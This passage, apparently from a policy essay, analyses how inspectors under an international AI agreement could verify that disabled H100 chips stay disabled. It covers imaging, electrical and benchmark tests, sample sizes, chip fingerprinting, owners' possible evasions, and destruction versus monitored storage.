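Imaging is the closest equivalent to opening a panel on an aircraft. An X-ray could show whether the memory is still inside the package without damaging the chip. To see the circuits, technicians have to strip the chip one layer at a time and scan each layer with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests this as a precise way to check a chip's true performance when inspectors don't trust its designer. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers. To save time, a laboratory could strip 100 copies at once, each to a different layer, but that would destroy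 about $3 million worth of H100s at 2025 prices.

Electron microscopes can also miss changes. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) examines what happens when a dishonest manufacturer replaces a small standard circuit with one that looks very similar but behaves differently. Analysts who rely on ordinary microscope images may not notice the switch. More sensitive imaging, which picks up the chemical treatment of the silicon, might reveal it, but according to the paper, imaging a whole chip this way would probably be costly and difficult.

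Electrical tests are faster and leave the chip usable. Inspectors measure the chip's power use or other electrical behaviour and compare the results with those from the sample chips. According to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), statistical tests of this kind are worse than imaging at locating a change, and they may need larger samples to keep false alarms down. Electrical tests would also have trouble distinguishing a permanently disabled matrix unit from one the owner had switched off and could switch back on, since both would draw little power.

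The most direct test is to give the chip AI work and time it. A chip that does the work at full speed is still capable. A slow result is much weaker evidence that the chip is disabled, because the owner wants it to do badly and could install firmware that slows it during the inspection, then replace that firmware afterwards.

Inspectors would therefore have to move the chip to a machine they trusted and load firmware designed to turn everything on. Even that might not be enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that malicious firmware can hide its properties from a software check, in which case technicians may have to strip and scan the memory that stores the firmware.

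| Test | What it can detect | Cost | Capable chips it could miss | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | Missing memory and other large parts | Fairly low | Those with working circuits that should be dead | Unlikely |
| Layer-by-layer imaging | Cut or altered circuits | High, and it destroys the chip | Those with look-alike circuits or a reversible firmware lock | Possible if the images are poor |
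| Electrical measurement | Unusual power use or signals | Fairly low | Those with circuits that are only switched off | More likely, because chips vary |
| Benchmark run | AI work at a speed the chip should no longer reach | Low, once inspectors have a trusted machine | Those that hidden firmware slows down | Unlikely |

The costs and errors in the table are rough judgements. Most research on these methods is about finding a circuit that a manufacturer has secretly added. Inspectors of disabled chips would have the easier job of checking a known circuit in a known place. But they would also have to judge whether anyone could make it work again, and the research hardly covers that.

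The tests would work best together. Before the parties to the agreement accepted a disabling method, laboratories could take apart a few chips to find out whether it was permanent. Inspectors could then use benchmarks to check that the company had applied the method to the whole batch. Taking chips apart would be a poor way to catch individual cheating, because if 1 per cent of a batch still worked, a random sample of five chips would include a working one only about 5 per cent of the time.

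### Why the owner shouldn't be able to refuse a test

When a helicopter's owner refused to switch on a weapon component, CFE inspectors could still see that the launch rails and the missile sight were gone. If a chip's owner refused a benchmark run, inspectors would see only a sealed package and a serial number. A chip agreement should therefore require the benchmark run, or at least keep counting any chip whose owner refuses it.

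The owner would reasonably worry about exposing secrets. A cloud company's machines hold its software and its customers' data, so the company should be allowed to erase the machines before the inspection. The inspectors could bring a standard test program, so they wouldn't need to see any of the company's AI models.

The test could also limit what inspectors learn. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses giving inspectors only a yes or no when they check how a company has used its chips. Similarly, a machine that both sides had examined could report only whether a chip passed or failed, without revealing its exact speed and power use. But other governments would then have little to study during the 30 days for objections. One solution would be to seal the measurements and open them only if a government objected.

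The same paper suggests that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. They could also run chip tests, and an owner might trust them more than a rival's engineers.

Taking a chip apart raises a harder problem, because it can expose secrets that belong to the chip's designer rather than its owner. A Chinese company that handed over an H100 would be exposing Nvidia's work. The paper notes that thieves have reportedly taken much of the leading chip designs, so disclosure might do less harm than it seems. That would probably not reassure Nvidia, and an agreement would do better to limit such examinations to a few chips in a laboratory that the designer had approved.

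### How many chips to test

A CFE team with 12 trainers to examine could look inside every one. It needed to, because a team that checked only six would have had a 50% chance of missing a single trainer that was still armed. Inspectors could not examine 10,000 chips with the same care, so they would have to check a random sample.

Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 chips, or 1 per cent, still have working matrix units. The chance that the first chip drawn is properly disabled is 9,900 in 10,000. If it is, the chance for the second is 9,899 in 9,999, and so on. The chance that a sample of *n* chips contains none of the 100 is the product of the first *n* of these fractions:

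(9,900 ÷ 10,000) × (9,899 ÷ 9,999) × (9,898 ÷ 9,998) × …

The probability of drawing no capable chips falls just below 5 per cent after 294 chips, so a sample of that size has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

| Capable chips among 10,000 | Sample needed for a 95 per cent chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 |
| 100 | 294 |
| 17 | 1,615 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

The row for 17 chips matters because 17 working H100s would exceed the limit of 16 in the draft by Scher and colleagues. If a company hid that many in the batch, inspectors who tested 294 chips would have only about a 40 per cent chance of finding any of them.

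Testing 294 chips looks feasible. If each test took half an hour, including fitting the chip, and inspectors could test eight chips at a time, they would need about 18 and a half hours. That fits into the two days CFE inspectors had at a site. Testing 1,615 chips at the same rate would take about 101 hours.

Inspectors should draw individual chips rather than whole servers, even though this means opening many more machines. H100s often come eight to a server, so inspectors could test 296 chips more quickly by choosing 37 servers. But a dishonest company could put its 100 capable chips together in 13 of its 1,250 servers, and a random choice of 37 servers would include at least one of those 13 only about 32 per cent of the time.

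The figure of 294 also assumes that the test always detects a capable chip. If it misses one in five, the chance of catching the company falls to about 91 per cent, and the inspectors need a sample of about 370 to raise it back to 95 per cent. These figures assume that the misses are accidental. If the company has found firmware that defeats the test every time, a larger sample won't help.

If a test wrongly flags 1 per cent of properly disabled chips, a sample of 294 from an honest company will produce at least one false alarm about 95 per cent of the time. The results would look much like those from the dishonest batch, so inspectors would have to check each flagged chip by another method before anyone accused the company of cheating.

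The company must also not know in advance which chips the inspectors will choose. The inspectors should draw the serial numbers after the whole batch has arrived and collect the chips themselves. If the company fetched them, it could substitute properly disabled chips for the ones drawn.

### Telling one chip from another

A company could pass every test and then swap the chips. It could keep the certificates of 10,000 disabled H100s, attach their serial numbers to working H100s, and use or sell the working chips. It could also present the same disabled chips again in the next batch. A dishonest air force could have done much the same with serial-number plates on trainers, but chips are far easier to move and there are many more of them.

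Stickers and printed numbers give very little protection. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men with diverting AI servers to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers and sent many of them on to China. Before a US inspection, one of the men and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto non-working dummy servers. One of the accused, a co-founder of the server manufacturer Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty (Fortune, 2026). Inspectors who insisted on switching on a few servers would have detected such a trick immediately.

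An identifier inside the chip is harder to move to another chip. The H100 can prove its identity by signing a message with a secret cryptographic key it contains. But anyone who extracts the key can make another chip pass for the original, and a government that owned the chips could spend as long as it liked trying. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that Nvidia did not design this security system to withstand advanced attackers with physical access to the chip, and mentions focused ion beams and laser microscopes as possible tools for extracting the key.

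Physical fingerprints don't require a stored secret. Manufacturing leaves tiny random differences between chips of the same model, for example in how fast signals travel through them. Even the manufacturer can't predict or control these differences, as *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026) explains. A circuit that turns them into an identifier is called a physical unclonable function.

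Tee and Happel found a way to fingerprint existing AI chips with software alone. Their program makes the chip's processor blocks race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they get there. The order depends on the chip and on a number that the inspector supplies, so an owner can't replay an old answer. In a test of 24 Nvidia H200s, a single run of about 2.9 seconds identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and the better of two runs identified every chip correctly.

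This result is promising, but the test covered only 24 chips. Even a perfect result on that many is statistically compatible with an error rate of 1.5 per cent, which would mean 150 wrong matches among 10,000 chips. Telling 10,000 chips apart is also harder than telling 24 apart. Tee and Happel say researchers still need to find out whether the fingerprints survive transport, restarts and temperature changes, and whether an attacker could imitate them.

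*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a timing fingerprint that stayed the same under heavy load on each of two Nvidia chips, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. Because these are different products, the experiment doesn't show that the method can distinguish two chips of the same model.

Disabling a chip might change its fingerprint. If the company turned off whole processor blocks, the race between them would probably come out differently, so inspectors would have to take fingerprints before and after the work. If the company disabled only the matrix units, the fingerprint might not change at all. Inspectors could then still use it to identify the chip, but they would have to repeat the benchmark to check whether someone had re-enabled the matrix units.

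### After the chips are sold

Later checks would be much harder for chips than for aircraft, because a chip fits in a bag and a private owner can resell it abroad. A certified trainer aircraft stayed with an air force and needed a runway. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that lost or stolen AI chips would be hard to find because from a distance they are difficult to tell from other computers.

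Small groups of chips are the hardest to locate. Scher and colleagues think that governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. If the company sold its batch to universities, governments would have to find hundreds of small sites instead of one large site.

If each buyer took eight chips, there would be 1,250 buyers, and a random sample of 294 chips would be spread among about 265 of them. Visiting each of those buyers once would take nearly twice as many inspections as the whole Soviet Union would have had to accept in a year under the CFE quota (about 137), and would cover only one batch from one company.

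A register of owners would help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that data-centre operators register their chips and the chips' locations, and estimates that governments could set this up in less than a year. The draft by Scher and colleagues has a looser rule for small groups of chips, calling only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales. Certified chips would need the stricter rule, because a restored chip is dangerous only if it ends up with many others, and a buyer would collect them through unrecorded sales.

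Inspectors wouldn't have to visit every owner, because they could send a fingerprint challenge over the internet and use the response time to check roughly where the chip was. Tee and Happel designed their method for this purpose. The check could confirm that a university still had the chip, but not that the chip was still disabled, since a remote owner could easily slow it down for a benchmark.

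An agreement should also cover chips that go missing. If an owner couldn't produce a certified chip, governments could count it at its full original value, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does with broken chips. This would give the country responsible a reason to keep track of its chips. The rule would be harsh on a university that had thrown away an old server, so owners would need an easy way to report a chip for supervised destruction.

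### Destroying chips or keeping them under watch

Governments could avoid much of this work by destroying the chips instead. Once inspectors have watched a machine shred an H100 and recorded its serial number, they don't need to know whether a fuse is reversible or who owns the chip five years later.

Destruction also gives other countries more time to react if a government abandons the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping chips could let a country move quickly towards superintelligence before others could stop it. They think rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments dismantled both the chips and the industry that makes them.

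In their draft, they still prefer monitored facilities, where owners could keep using the chips. A company that had to move its chips to a larger data centre could still reach them remotely. They argue that because current chips have weak security, such facilities are the only feasible option short of destroying all the chips. MIRI adds that there would have to be few enough facilities for inspectors to monitor. Concentrating the chips also makes it easier for other countries to disable them if their owner breaks the rules.

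The case for certified reuse is partly financial. Replacing the company's 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million at 2025 prices, and shredding them would leave it with nothing. Disabled chips would still be worth something to people who run simulations, so a government that had to compensate owners would pay less. It would also face less opposition at home.

Certification would also have a security advantage over monitored storage. Monitored H100s keep their full computing power, so a government that expelled the inspectors could use all 10,000 the next day. With their matrix units disabled, the same chips would have the capacity of about 1,400 H100s by the formula in the draft. This advantage disappears if the government can quickly restore the matrix units.

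Monitored storage would probably be better for the company in the example, because universities could run their simulations remotely on undamaged chips and inspectors would have only one site to watch. Certified reuse makes more sense where monitoring would cost more than the chips are worth, as with a few older chips in a hospital or a laboratory that can't send its data elsewhere. It would also suit chip models that the factory had permanently limited, because the manufacturer could record the chips' fingerprints before selling them and inspectors could test samples at the factory. If an owner insisted on taking a large batch of powerful chips out of monitoring, destroying them would be safer.
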